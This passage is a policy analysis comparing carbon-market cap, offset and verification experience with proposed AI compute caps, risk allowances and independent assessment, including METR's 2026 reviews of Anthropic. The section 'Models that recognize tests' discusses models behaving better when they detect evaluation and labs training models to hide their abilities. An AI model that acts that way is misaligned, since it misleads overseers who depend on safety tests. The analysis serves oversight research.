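A supply cap has the drawback of treating every use alike. A chip that runs a hospital's software counts as much as one that trains a new frontier model, and its owner can switch it between those uses. A cap would also give countries that couldn't buy enough chips a strong reason to build their own factories. It would slow the growth of total compute for some years, but it couldn't replace limits on what developers do with the chips they have.

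### Agreement between countries

Any remedy that one country applies alone leaves foreign developers free to continue at home. Emissions research suggests that bringing the largest of them under the cap would help greatly. Across the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, covering another 10% of world emissions lowered the leakage rate by about 4.7 percentage points, while measures such as border charges lowered it by about 9 points in total. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the EU's efforts.

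AI should benefit even more, because most of the leading developers are in two countries. An agreement between the United States and China could cover nearly every developer close to the frontier, at least for a few years, whereas a climate agreement between them would leave out most countries with large emissions. AI Futures Project expects that an international agreement could gain years, and possibly decades, compared with about a year for an American slowdown.

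Such an agreement would be much harder to set up. The two governments would have to accept the same auditors or find another way to trust each other's reports, and each would worry about "dark compute", chips that the other had hidden. If they rushed into an agreement before they could check compliance, AI Futures Project thinks each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. The group therefore wants governments to start now on developing tools to check what data centres are doing and on preventing large stocks of unmonitored chips from accumulating.

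## Deciding whether safety work can earn credits

Under an offset scheme, a company inside the cap pays somebody outside it to cut emissions. It receives a credit for each tonne cut and surrenders the credits in place of allowances. The EU let companies do this until 2020. *Out of balance* (Graichen, Gores and colleagues, 2026) explains that a July 2026 proposal would bring international credits back indirectly, by having the EU buy up to 260 million of them with auction revenue. A similar rule for AI could give developers extra allowances, or a lower risk weight, for funding safety research or adding safeguards.

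Suppose capped companies hold allowances for 100 tonnes and buy credits for another ten, so they can emit 110 tonnes. If the projects they paid for cut ten tonnes, total emissions are the same as before. If the projects cut only four, the total rises by six, even though every company has complied.

The number of credits a project earns depends on a baseline, which is an estimate of what it would have emitted without credits. A cut is "additional" if it would not have happened without the money from credits. The seller usually knows more than the regulator about what would have happened, and earns more if the baseline is too high. The buyer has little reason to object, because a false credit covers a tonne of emissions just as a real one does.

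The EU's credits came from two programs under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The Clean Development Mechanism credited projects in developing countries, and Joint Implementation credited projects in countries with their own emission targets.

### Factories that profited from their waste

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. The Clean Development Mechanism counted one tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A typical factory in the program produced three tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant, so destroying the HFC-23 from each tonne of refrigerant could earn 351 credits, worth about €3,500 at €10 each. Destroying the gas cost about €90, so a factory could earn about twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant itself, which sold for about €1,600.

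Regulators saw the danger, so they admitted only existing factories and limited each one's credits according to its output and waste rate in the early 2000s. But Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) point out in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* that regulators announced the program in 2003 and used data up to 2004, which gave factories time to raise their baselines. Output at participating factories grew by about 50% from 2002 to 2004, compared with the 33% analysts had expected, though some of that growth may have come from ordinary demand. The factories' waste rates averaged 2.99%, just under the 3% maximum that regulators would credit, while one advanced plant elsewhere had reached 1.37%.

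Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found clearer evidence in the years that followed. As Munnings and colleagues summarize it, one factory sharply reduced or even stopped production when it could earn no more credits for the period. The campaign group EIA (2010) likewise reported that several factories' yearly output matched the amount eligible for credits. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, reported that every Joint Implementation project in Russia that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, another powerful greenhouse gas, increased its production of waste gas.

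Despite these incentives, the HFC-23 credits may not have raised emissions overall. Munnings and colleagues studied 12 factories, 11 of them in China, and compared their credits with forecasts of what they would have emitted without the program. The baselines stayed fixed while refrigerant production grew, so factories also destroyed gas for which they received no credit. In the middle forecast, these uncredited cuts almost exactly cancelled out the false credits. Under other forecasts, the result ranged from about 118 million tonnes of extra emissions to a net cut of 503 million. That range is too wide to settle whether the credits raised emissions, but the uncredited cuts show that a strict baseline can make up for some cheating. The EU had already banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market in 2013.

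### Cuts that would have happened anyway

Joint Implementation had a safeguard against false credits. A country had to cancel one unit of its national emissions budget for every credit it issued. If the credit was false, the country would have to make the cut somewhere else. But Russia and Ukraine had budgets well above their actual emissions, so they could cancel units they would never need.

*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) used public documents to assess whether a random sample of 60 projects had needed the credits to go ahead. The claim that they had was implausible for 73% of the credits and questionable for another 12%. These judgments are subjective, but some cases were blatant. In Ukraine, 78 projects earned credits for preventing fires in heaps of coal waste, mostly by digging out the leftover coal. Almost all registered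 in 2012, at least four years after the work had started. Their figures implied that together they had produced about 30% of the country's coal.

Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that the program raised world emissions by about 600 million tonnes. Companies in the EU had used most of the credits, which in effect added other countries' excess allowances to the EU's market and undermined its cap by some 400 million tonnes.

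Wind farms ought to be easier to judge, since their profits depend heavily on size and location. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) collected data on 1,346 Indian wind farms, 476 of them registered for credits. They looked for credited farms that were bigger, windier and closer to the grid than a farm built without credits in the same state and year. For example, one developer received credits for a 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi. Ten miles away at Surajbari, another developer built a 7.5-megawatt farm without credits, even though it had weaker wind and a longer connection to the grid. If the smaller farm was worth building without credits, the larger one almost certainly was too.

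At least 257 of the credited farms fit this description, and they account for 52% of the credits. The true share is probably higher, because this method finds only the most obvious cases. A farm could be better on all three measures and still have a hidden cost, but the result held when Calel and colleagues compared farms within the same village or with the same make of turbine. Choosing farms by lottery would have wasted fewer credits.

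Officials had tried to screen out such projects. Developers had to show that their expected return would fall below a benchmark without credits and rise above it with them. But the developers supplied the figures, and officials often couldn't check them.

Credits can also help a polluter grow. In *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets*, Chen, Ryan and Xu (2025) studied Chinese manufacturers that sold credits, mostly for saving energy. The companies had forecast a 20% fall in emissions, but according to the researchers' VoxDev summary, *Paying to pollute* (2025), their emissions rose by 49% over four years relative to similar companies. In their model, 35 percentage points of the rise came from fast-growing companies being more likely to take part, and the other 14 came from the projects themselves, which made production cheaper and so encouraged companies to expand.

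The widest review is *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024). It combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had received almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all those issued worldwide. Each study compared the projects with a credible alternative, such as similar land or households outside the program. Probst and colleagues divided the estimated cuts by the number of credits and found that less than 16% of the credits stood for real reductions.

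| Type of project | Share of credits that stood for real cuts |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6 | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No statistically significant cut |
| Improved forest management | No statistically significant cut |

The average might differ for the four fifths of credits that these studies don't cover. HFC-23 projects do best despite their notorious incentives, probably because factories had no other commercial reason to destroy the gas. Wind farms sell electricity, so many developers would have built them anyway.

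### Baselines for safety work

AI safety research is more like wind power than HFC-23 in this respect. Labs already do some of it, partly because customers want reliable models and partly because a serious accident would hurt business.

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and would use five for safety research without any scheme. The regulator offers one training allowance for each unit of safety research. If every unit counts, the lab receives five allowances for work it had already planned. The regulator could instead credit only the units above a baseline of five, but that baseline would soon be too low. A cap on training alone doesn't limit the lab's total compute, which could quadruple in a year. The lab would then do 20 units of safety research at its usual 5% and receive 15 allowances without changing its plans.

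A baseline set as a share of compute would avoid that error, but the regulator would still have to guess what each lab would have done without credits. The labs that had already planned the most safety work would be the most eager to join. Rewarding careful labs isn't bad in itself, but giving them allowances for work they had already planned lets the industry do more training without any additional safety work.

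Risk allowances create a different problem, because they already reward safety. If better monitoring cuts a lab's hazard from 0.03 to 0.02, the lab needs one fewer allowance of 0.01 and can sell the spare. If it also earned a credit for the improvement, it could sell that too, and its rivals could add 0.02 of hazard in exchange for a cut of 0.01. Under a risk cap, credits therefore make sense only for reducing dangers that the cap doesn't cover, such as those from small or foreign developers.

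### Making a riskier model first

AI labs could also use the HFC-23 factories' trick if credits rewarded improvement. Suppose one lab builds safeguards into a model from the start, so its hazard is 0.01 throughout. Another lab leaves out a cheap safeguard, has its first version assessed at 0.05, then adds the safeguard and lowers the hazard to 0.01. The second lab earns four allowances of 0.01 and the first earns none, even though their finished models are equally safe and the second lab ran a more dangerous model in the meantime.

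A common benchmark would remove this incentive. If the regulator expected a hazard of 0.02 from any model of that ability, both labs would earn one allowance. Benchmarks worked well for nitric acid plants in western Europe, which earned Joint Implementation credits only for cutting emissions below a strict standard. Of the six largest project types, Kollmuss and colleagues rated only nitric acid highly. But nitric acid plants all make the same product, and a regulator may have nothing to compare with the most advanced AI model.

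Christoph's risk weights are safer than credits here because they depend on how good a developer's safeguards are now rather than how much they have improved. They could still encourage growth, as credits did among Chinese manufacturers. A developer whose weight falls from 1.5 to 0.8 can use almost 1.9 times as much compute with the same allowances. If its safeguards actually made each unit of compute only 20% less dangerous, using all of that compute would raise its total danger by half.

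Even a regulator who knows the true baseline may end up paying a company to reduce a danger that the company created. Calel (2011), in a comment also titled *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, describes a company deciding whether to start a dirty project that would be unprofitable without credits. The regulator may threaten to refuse the credits, but once the project is running, paying for clean-up equipment would reduce emissions, so the company expects the regulator to give in. A lab could likewise train a dangerous model and then ask for credits for containing it.

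An AI regulator should be able to resist this better than the regulator in Calel's model, which ignores the extra emissions that credits permit elsewhere. If it counted them, it would gain nothing by giving in. An AI regulator could also forbid the lab to run the AI model without safeguards.

### Separating safety from capability research

AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. Companies know more about their research than regulators do, and most of it will probably improve both safety and capabilities. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

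The group's answer is to require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on published safety research, which rivals could use too. The share would start at about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. If the arrangement produced useful safety work, the share could rise to 25%. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

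If safety work must be published, a company may keep its best models and methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the results less relevant. The group would therefore allow some exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for more. Alternatively, auditors could judge privately whether the work was really about safety and estimate how much it would improve the company's models.

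Requiring companies to publish their safety research would work less well as a check on credits than on a minimum requirement. Publication discourages companies from passing off secret capability research as safety work, but it doesn't show that the research was useful or that the company wouldn't have done it anyway. A company that publishes worthless research wastes its own compute under either policy, but a credit scheme would also give it allowances to train more.

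Even genuine safety research can speed up AI development. AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that devoting 25% of compute to published safety research would advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5% directly to capability research. If a lab earned one training allowance for each unit of compute it used for safety research, 25 units of safety research would advance capabilities as much as five units of capability research and also allow the lab 25 more units of training.

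### When credits could help

The best argument for credits is that they can bring in people a cap doesn't reach. Before the Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries released all of their HFC-23 into the air. Once credits were available, every eligible factory joined, and Munnings and colleagues estimate that emissions fell by about 620 million tonnes during the first crediting periods. Malte Toetzke, who co-wrote the 2024 review, told his university, TUM (2024), that credits can be an important investment in projects that are hard to finance otherwise. He would restrict them to such projects.

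A regulator should grant credits only for work that the seller has no other good reason to do and whose result can be measured. The baseline should come from a strict benchmark or from years before anyone knew about the scheme. The regulator can also allow for error by issuing fewer credits than the claimed cut. If only 16% of claimed cuts were real, it would have to issue about one credit for every six tonnes claimed. But the projects that depended on the money would then be the first to drop out. HFC-23 was an exception because destroying it was so cheap. At the prices given earlier, a factory could have covered its costs with one credit for every 30 tonnes.

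Some AI projects might qualify for credits. For example, a capped lab could pay to protect a small developer's model from theft, if the developer couldn't afford to and inspectors could check the work. The regulator would still have to estimate how much danger this removed. General safety research would rarely qualify, because its effects are harder to measure and labs have their own reasons to do it.

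Direct funding seems better than credits for most safety research. Destroying all the HFC-23 in the developing world would have cost about $31 million a year, but buyers were on course to pay hundreds of millions of euros for the credits. Munnings and colleagues suggest paying for the equipment directly, and Calel would do the same if regulators couldn't credibly refuse credits. Somebody has to provide the money for direct funding, whereas credits attract private buyers. An AI regulator that auctioned its allowances could use the revenue to fund research. If 84% of that research would have happened anyway, the regulator would waste most of the money, but no lab would receive extra allowances.

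## Verifying reports and preventing fraud

False credits enter a scheme when a regulator can't check what sellers claim. Companies under the cap are also tempted to underreport their emissions, because each tonne they leave out saves them the price of an allowance. The Acid Rain Program largely avoided this by giving power plants very little discretion in how they reported.

### Monitors in the chimney

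Coal-burning units must have instruments in the chimney that measure the concentration of sulphur dioxide and the flow of gas. Plants use these measurements to calculate their hourly emissions, which they report to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Operators test the instruments daily, and specialist testers regularly compare the readings with their own. The EPA also has programs to check the testers' competence and the calibration gases.

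The eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, part of the US federal regulations, require a plant to report a substitute value for any hour in which it burns fuel without a valid monitor reading. The substitutes get harsher as the monitor becomes less reliable. If the monitor has worked at least 95% of the time and the gap lasts no more than a day, the plant reports the average of the readings just before and after. If the monitor has worked between 80% and 90% of the time, the plant reports its highest reading from the previous 720 hours of good data. Below 80%, the plant must report the highest concentration it could produce.

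A plant with an unreliable monitor therefore tends to need more allowances than it would with a good one. Plants have responded by keeping their monitors running. According to EPA's *Monitoring Insights* (2021), the substitute values most likely to overstate emissions make up at most 0.2% of the data on sulphur dioxide concentration and 0.5% of the data on gas flow.

The penalty was also simple. In the early years, the $2,000 fine for each uncovered ton was roughly ten or more times the price of an allowance, and the EPA deducted the missing allowances from the plant's account for the next year. Nobody had to prove in court how much harm the extra sulphur had done. With hourly data and automatic fines, a plant had almost nothing to gain from holding too few allowances to cover its emissions.

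### Fraud in the allowance market

The most expensive frauds in the EU's carbon market involved taxes on allowance trades, not the measurement of emissions. In December 2009 Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that this tax fraud had cost governments about €5 billion in 18 months. It thought criminals accounted for up to 90% of trading in some countries.

Fraudulent traders exploited value-added tax, which sellers collect and pass on to the government. Business buyers can claim back the tax they pay, and sellers don't charge it on sales to companies in other EU countries. A fraudulent trader bought allowances abroad without tax, sold them at home with tax added, and disappeared without paying the government. At a rate of 20%, it kept €200,000 in tax on allowances worth €1 million. The buyer could then sell the allowances abroad and claim back the €200,000 it had paid, so the government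 refunded money it had never received. Traders could then repeat the fraud with the same allowances.

Allowances suited this fraud because they were valuable, existed only as entries in a register and could change hands in seconds. Some governments stopped it by no longer charging tax on allowances. Others made the buyer pay the tax directly to the government, so the seller had nothing to steal. Europol reported that trading fell by up to 90% in the countries that acted first.

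Thieves also stole allowances from the registers. In January 2010 they tricked several German companies into revealing their passwords and took about 250,000 allowances. That November, the cement maker Holcim lost 1.6 million from its account in Romania. After more thefts in January 2011, including 475,000 allowances from an account in the Czech Republic, the European Commission suspended transfers in every national register, and some stayed closed for months. The EU later replaced these registers with a single one that has stricter checks on account holders and a delay before transfers take effect.

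A third problem was the resale of credits that companies had already used. In 2010 Hungary sold about two million offset credits that companies had surrendered to it. The sale was legal under the Kyoto Protocol because Hungary had spare national units to replace them. But some of the credits reappeared on a European exchange, where an unsuspecting company could have bought them to cover its own emissions. Exchanges briefly stopped trading, and the Commission closed the loophole.

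The tax frauds and thefts cost taxpayers and account holders a great deal, but they did not loosen the cap, because each allowance still covered only one tonne of emissions. A credit that companies used twice would have loosened it by covering two tonnes.

An AI scheme could avoid most of these frauds. Because it would cover only a few large developers, a regulator could open accounts only for companies it had checked, hold each transfer for a day or two, and delete allowances as soon as companies surrendered them. Excluding banks and brokers would leave fewer traders to keep prices competitive, but a secure register seems worth that loss.

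### Faked tests and friendly auditors

Measurement fraud is more serious because it undermines the cap. China's national carbon market, which began trading in 2021, lets power plants calculate their emissions from the amount of coal they burn and its carbon content. A plant that didn't test its coal had to use a default value well above the carbon content of most coal. In March 2022 China's environment ministry accused four consulting and testing firms of faking data, partly by tampering with coal samples and test reports.

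The same kind of pessimistic default that kept American plants honest gave Chinese plants a reason to falsify their measurements. At about 50 yuan a tonne, hiding 100,000 tonnes of emissions saved a plant 5 million yuan, while the maximum fine for a false report was 30,000 yuan. The ministry later lowered the default by about 8%, which slightly weakened the incentive to cheat. Harsh defaults work only if the regulator also checks the measurements that companies use to avoid them.

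Outside auditors can check reports, but they may need checking too. In Gujarat, India, many factories had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system on 473 factories over two years. About half kept the old arrangement. For the others, the researchers picked auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, those auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

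Auditors under the old arrangement reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. The trial tested several changes together, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed.

A second team could measure the same chimney and show that the Gujarat auditors were wrong. Forecasts are harder to check. Since 2007, German banks have been able to use their own models, with the regulator's approval, to estimate how likely borrowers are to default. A lower estimate reduces a loan's risk weight, so the bank needs less capital for it. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that banks systematically understated these risks, and that banks with more to gain understated them more.

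In an earlier version of the study, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models predicted. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than others, although their risk weights were lower. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk.

The same could happen with Christoph's risk weights, since a lower weight saved a developer $70 million on one training run in the earlier example. Behn and colleagues could expose the banks because they could check whether thousands of borrowers repaid their loans, but nobody will ever have that many AI catastrophes to compare with a developer's forecasts.

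### Metering compute in 2026

Verifying compute is much more like verifying sulphur emissions than bank loans. Chips are physical objects, they use a lot of power, and a company can log what each one does. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* concludes that outsiders can already verify, or soon will be able to verify, how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is and how the developer divides it between training and inference, but that no one can yet reliably verify a model's inner workings.

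A regulator can send auditors, demand records that are hard to falsify, protect employees who report cheating or build monitoring into the hardware. Hardware monitoring is the least certain of these options. Meters added to existing data centres could record the chips' power use and the traffic between them, and reveal tampering, but they couldn't establish what the chips were computing. Chips with built-in verification could reveal more but would take several years to come into wide use. Experts disagree about whether such methods could satisfy rival governments. The most optimistic expect them to cost tens of millions of dollars and be ready for mass production in two years, while the most pessimistic think they will never work.

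In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose relying at first on human inspectors with continuous physical access to chips. The inspectors' first job would be to distinguish training from the use of finished models. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together (about $500,000 worth in 2025). To find hidden chips, governments would combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence and tips from employees.

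A government that only wanted to regulate its own companies would need much less, because it could enter their buildings and demand their records. AI Futures Project thinks harsh penalties, together with interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers, might be enough to verify how companies divide their compute. It would still prefer to have auditors inside the companies.

No company has to accept such a check, however. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They had also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. A regulator would need this check most under a compute cap, so companies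 should not be able to cancel it.

A regulator could also copy the sulphur program's treatment of missing data. Suppose a lab's chips could do 100 units of training a month, but the lab uses them for only 40. If it loses the records for a tenth of the month, the regulator could assume that every chip was training at full speed during the gap. The lab would need 36 allowances for the recorded time and ten for the gap, for a total of 46 instead of 40. This would give it a good reason to keep its records, although auditors would have to make sure it didn't invent them.

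### What outsiders learned at Anthropic

Risk assessment also progressed in 2026, but it is far from producing a number that companies could trade. METR's work at Anthropic probably comes closest to the risk assessments that AI Futures Project wants governments to require. Anthropic let METR see more over the autumn, as the table shows. METR's September assessment (2026) covered the model Claude Mythos 5.1. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the company's August report on its own risks. The November study was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

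| | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September | Company data, including scores on 212 benchmarks, an interview and ten working days' access to the model | Could review and edit it, but METR approved the final version |
| October | The company's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
| November | Eleven weeks of work, about 15 interviews and extensive internal data | Could redact it, and did |

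In November METR also published a second review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. "Less than two" was therefore defensible, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

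If a company pays more once a risk score reaches two, it has a reason to report 1.97 as "less than two" and leave out the uncertainty. A risk weight that rises gradually would reduce the gain from such small differences. The EU made a similar change when it smoothed the rules of its allowance reserve.

Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, in which case releasing them could increase the risk METR was assessing. But outsiders have to trust METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal.

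### How far apart the estimates are

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. Its main calculation, based on a combined score from many benchmarks, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

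If a developer's risk weight were proportional to this speed-up, the developer could need 2.6 times as many allowances under one method as under another. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the evidence wouldn't settle which weight was right. The developer would argue for the method that produced the lowest weight.

Other estimates add to the confusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average. The polls measure something different, since faster staff still have to wait for training runs and many of their experiments fail.

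All of these people were estimating something that had already happened, with data to guide them. The chance of an AI catastrophe is harder to estimate. Scher and colleagues quote estimates of 20% from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would turn out extremely badly. These forecasts are for AI as a whole, and estimating one company's risk for the next month would require much finer judgments.

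AI Futures Project's remedy is to average several assessors' estimates, which helps if their errors differ. But a simple average depends heavily on the highest estimate. Suppose three assessors put a company's risk at 0.2%, 1% and 5% a month. The average is about 2.1%. If the company persuades the third assessor to go down to 2%, the average falls to about 1.1%. Using the middle estimate would keep the figure at 1%, but it would ignore the third assessor even if they had noticed a real danger.

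Companies also currently volunteer some bad news. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings to reflect uncertainty, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Under risk weights, raising a rating like this could cost the company millions of dollars. A rule could waive penalties for problems that a company reports promptly, but the company would still need more allowances if the problem made its models riskier.

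### Models that recognize tests

Safety tests are informative only if a model acts the same way in ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave AI models records of conversations and tasks and asked how likely each record was to come from a test. In random pairs of one test and one real case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher score about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 92% for people. Today's models are considerably more capable.

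If a model can recognize a test, assessors can't rule out that it behaves better during the test. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur, one of METR's concerns was that awareness of tests could weaken the evidence of good behaviour.

Companies might also train a model to hide its abilities during tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this. They could train the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and use other AI systems to search the company's records for evidence that it trained the model to underperform. Neither method would necessarily reveal a model that was capable and well behaved in tests but dangerous elsewhere.

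An error of this kind would affect every lab whose models recognize tests. In an earlier example, a government issued 51 risk allowances, each permitting 0.01 of hazard, to limit the chance of catastrophe to 40%. If assessors detected only half of the true hazard, the allowances would permit a total hazard of 1.02, and the chance of catastrophe would be 64%.

### Choosing and paying assessors

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company's evaluators shouldn't own shares in it or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

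An unpaid assessor can still depend on the company it assesses. METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR deserves credit for disclosing these pressures, but they are like those on the Gujarat auditors, with access and jobs in place of fees.

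Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would not count as independent under the rules for accountants. Some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR has too few staff and objects that Anthropic can withdraw its authority at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers. Even with those powers, German regulators approved bank models that understated risk.

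METR's findings are some evidence against Gyges's strongest claim, that METR can't act as a meaningful check at all. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had also concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claims about the risks of automated research, and had criticized the report's use of a staff survey, partly because the sample was small. But Anthropic didn't stand to lose any allowances, and METR might face much more pressure if its estimate determined how much a company could train.

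A public fund could pay the assessors, using auction revenue or a fee on every developer. The cost should be modest. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, so doing similar work at five companies all year would take 12 or 13 people. Covering every important risk would require many more, but their salaries would still be small compared with the $70 million a developer could save on one run.

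Finding qualified assessors may be harder. Random assignment worked in Gujarat because there were many auditors and factories. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and Anthropic is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. If only three or four organizations can do the work, each will assess the same companies repeatedly. The regulator could still assign assessors to companies, rotate teams and bar assessors from joining a company for a year or two after reviewing it. However, a long ban would deter some of the best candidates, because the companies hire people with the same skills.

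AI systems could do some of the verification. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of the company's August report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a disclosure that a Claude model was assessing its own maker. Such reviews are quick enough to repeat often. A regulator should use models from more than one developer and have people check a random sample of their findings.

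### Access and penalties

Assessors also need a right to see evidence even when the company would rather not share it. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Anthropic could decline individual requests during the November assessment, and METR neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models.

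A regulator could deal with redactions without publishing trade secrets by reading the full evidence itself and letting a second team of assessors read it too. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would use an existing power for the same purpose.

Regulators could also apply pessimistic defaults to risk when a company refuses to show evidence even to them. If assessors thought a developer's weight could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.5, the developer would pay the rate for 1.5 until it supplied evidence for a lower weight. This would encourage developers to share evidence, but also to produce evidence that only looked reassuring, like China's coal tests. Assessors would therefore have to choose some of the tests and run them without the developer's help.

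Penalties should depend on how likely a regulator is to catch cheating. If an allowance for one unit of compute costs $1 million and auditors discover one in five hidden units, a fine of $2 million per hidden unit has an expected cost of only $400,000. The fine would have to exceed $5 million to make hiding compute unprofitable. Even that might not deter a lab that expected an extra training run to improve its chance of winning the race. Suspending its right to train new models, or prosecuting executives who knowingly signed false reports, would probably deter it more.

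A penalty imposed after a large training run can't undo it, so developers should surrender allowances before they start. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system that could enforce this, in which developers notify a government before a large run and cloud companies check the notice before providing the chips. Inspectors would have to make that check at companies that own their data centres.

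Automatic fines suit compute reports because auditors can check them against the number of chips and the power they used. They don't suit risk estimates, because a year without a catastrophe doesn't show whether an estimate was right. A regulator could still punish a developer for destroying records, withholding test results or misleading assessors, since it might be able to prove these. Fining developers or assessors for estimates that later look wrong would mostly encourage them to hide their doubts.

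## Keeping the cap in force when it becomes costly

Fines and audits deter a company only while it expects the law behind them to survive. Suppose a lab can spend $100 million on a safer method that will save it $40 million a year in allowances for five years. If the cap is sure to last, the method saves $200 million. If the lab thinks there is a 40% chance each year that the government will drop the cap, starting with the first year, the expected saving is about $55 million. The method pays for itself only if the yearly chance of the cap being dropped is below about 22%.

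Doubt that a cap will last can also help to end it. A lab that didn't invest in reducing risk because it doubted the cap will need more allowances when the cap tightens, so it will have more reason to lobby against the cap.

### The end of the sulphur market

By the late 1990s, evidence about fine particles justified much deeper cuts in sulphur dioxide than the Acid Rain Program required. But the 1990 law gave the EPA no power to lower the cap. President George W. Bush asked Congress for a tighter one in 2002, and the bill died in committee in March 2005. That May, his administration tried to get the same result through a regulation, the Clean Air Interstate Rule. The rule would require power plants in the affected eastern states to surrender three allowances per ton instead of one. Companies could save allowances for use under the new rule, so they bid up the price before it took effect.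 The prices in the table come from Schmalensee and Stavins.

| Date | What was happening | Price per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 auction | Companies begin to expect tighter limits | $273 |
| 2005 auction | The new rule is close | $703 |
| 2005 peak | The EPA has issued the rule | over $1,200 |
| July 2008, before the ruling | The rule is under challenge in court | $315 |
| 11 July 2008 | The court strikes the rule down | $115 |
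| 2009 auction | The EPA is working on a replacement | $70 |
| 2012 auction | The replacement rule allows little trade between states | $0.56 |

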